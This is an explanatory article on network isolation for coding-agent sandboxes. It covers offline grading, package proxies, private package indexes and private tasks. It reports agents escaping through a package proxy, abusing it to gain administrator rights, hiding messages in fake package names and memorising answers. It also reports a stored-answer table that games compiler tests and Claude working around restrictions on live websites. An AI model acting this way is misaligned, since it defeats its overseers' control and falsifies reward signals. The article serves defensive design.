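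Some tasks need several containers, such as one for the agent and one for a database. In Reflection's system, the machine that hosts the sandbox supplies the extra container images as read-only files, so the sandbox doesn't need a network connection or a password to fetch them.

Packaging doesn't help when a test contacts a live website. Liu and colleagues couldn't grade nine SWE-bench Verified tasks offline for this reason. Four come from Requests, a Python library for web requests, four from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the plotting library Matplotlib. Some of the tests check whether links on live pages work. Agents had solved all nine tasks with the network open, but every offline attempt timed out. The researchers removed these tasks from their evaluation, along with eight that had other faults.

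The nine lost tasks are less than 2% of the benchmark, but if a developer trains a model only on tasks that work offline, the model gets less practice with code that uses the network.

Keeping such tasks in training would be worse, because correct patches would score 0. Yan and colleagues report that Amazon's check for them before training takes only 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, or about four to eight minutes.

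The network rules also add little time. At Amazon, creating a sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds without network guards and 3.7 seconds with guards for both incoming and outgoing traffic. A typical coding rollout lasts many minutes, so the extra second and a half hardly matters. However, the guards may make it harder to use gVisor, which separates programs from the host machine more strongly than Amazon's containers do, because gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that the outgoing guard uses.

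### Limits on the package proxy

Tasks that need current packages require a live connection to a package index, usually through a proxy. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped through such a proxy, GitLab recommended that operators block the proxy functions that package installers never use, such as administration, configuration and credential renewal, and limit the proxy's own connections to the indexes it serves. It also recommended monitoring the proxy and protecting it as if it were exposed to the internet, because it serves untrusted programs.

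The limit on outgoing connections reduces an agent's reach the most. An agent that took over the proxy could contact the Go index but not the rest of the web. It could still obtain calfeed's fix, because it is on a permitted index.

Blocking unused functions would have cut off access to the one that OpenAI's agents abused to become administrators. It would still allow ordinary package requests, which agents can use to send messages by writing them as made-up package names. Monitoring is more useful against those messages, and GitLab suggests an alert for repeated requests for packages that don't exist. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June.

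*Agent Sandboxing*, published in July 2026 by OpenHands, which sells a platform for coding agents, recommends a stricter design. The agent installs packages from a private index that holds only the ones it needs, and it has no outbound path, even through a proxy. Local imitations replace any other outside services. For calfeed, the index could hold the test packages and leave out version 1.8.1, all forks and nearly all unrelated software. Of the options here that still let the agent install packages, this one gives it the least.

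OpenHands suggests running this index on Artifactory or a competing product. OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in Artifactory, so the protection would have to come from limiting what the index can connect to. OpenHands writes that if the index is compromised, the agent fails but doesn't escape. That is true only if the index also can't reach the company's internal systems and a separate machine delivers new packages to it. Agents that share the index could still exchange messages through it unless it stores nothing for them.

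The private index also requires somebody to predict which packages an agent will need. OpenHands acknowledges that keeping the index and the imitation services up to date is inconvenient, but considers an escape worse.

OpenHands also proposes that a person approve risky actions, including installing system packages, and estimates that each approval would take about 30 seconds. This may be practical for an agent that works for one engineer. In training, one approval in each of a million rollouts would take more than 8,000 hours of human work, so the rules have to work without human approval.

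### Lost practice with packages

Engineers often have to find a suitable package, choose a version and adapt their code to it. An agent that always trains with a complete image never has to do this. Zarov and colleagues list limited capabilities as a drawback of blocking the network, but they don't quantify it.

The results of Pasiunaite and colleagues suggest that agents still need this practice. When the coding agent Claude Code had to find a safe version itself, it chose one that was still vulnerable in 64 of 307 upgrades. When it knew the recommended version and could run a vulnerability scan, it chose a vulnerable one in 13. Most of the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, and the study used Snyk's database to determine which versions were safe, so part of the gap may come from disagreements between databases. The study tested a finished model, so it doesn't show that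 training with a live index would have improved the choices, but an agent can't learn to choose between versions if its sandbox contains only one.

This loss seems acceptable for tasks like calfeed, where the bug is in the project's own code and a dated snapshot still lets the agent install and compare older packages. It is more serious for upgrades and many machine-learning tasks, where choosing something from outside is part of the task.

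### Removing the answer instead of the route

Developers can also leave the network open and use tasks with no published answer. Jain writes that Cursor prefers to evaluate agents on code from non-public repositories, partly because the agents can then use their tools as they would in real work. For public projects, Cursor used an allowlist of package indexes, which Jain calls a "best-effort control".

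If the developer replaces calfeed with a private calendar program and asks for a feature that nobody has written yet, the agent won't find the solution online, even with full access to GitHub and every package index. It may still search, as agents did on the original tasks in the previous section. But a search that finds nothing doesn't raise the reward in training, so the reward doesn't encourage searching. If the developer only closes one route to a public fix, the agent can still be rewarded for finding another.

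A fresh task also stops a model from answering from memory, which no network rule can do. In one of Avalon-M1's environments, agents bet on historical cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues think the agents probably remembered some results from earlier training. They altered the historical storms in a storm insurance simulator so that a model couldn't recognise the season.

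If a developer writes a new specification for a Markdown parser, the agent can still download a finished parser, so new wording alone doesn't make a task new. The answer can also leak inside the sandbox, even when the task is private. In 60 of Avalon-M1's environments, feedback or error messages revealed some form of the reference answer.

A program can sometimes generate fresh tasks. In Avalon-M1's C compiler environment, more thorough rewrites of the tests, such as writing the same numbers in a different form, made one agent's table of stored answers fail on 98.6% of programs. The complete solution, according to Zarov and colleagues, is to generate new programs for every build. This works for a compiler because a program can generate both the test and its correct output. A realistic feature request for a large codebase usually needs a person to write it, or at least to review it.

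Private code is also in limited supply. On an open network, an agent that can upload files could publish the codebase or its own solution, and later agents could then find the answer online. The developer therefore still needs to limit what leaves the sandbox.

Removing the answer doesn't limit an agent's access to general-purpose resources. Even if its task is private, an agent with an open network can still download models, store files elsewhere and contact other systems. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes on the package proxy during a task that needed a missing database file, and making the task private wouldn't have changed that.

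In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction, though Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Private tasks wouldn't have protected those websites, because the problem was what the model did to outside systems.

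The suspension covers evaluations, and applying it to every training task would be expensive. A developer could instead train on public bugs offline or with a dated snapshot, and allow live package access only for private tasks where agents have to choose their own packages. Those tasks would still need a proxy with the limits GitLab recommends.
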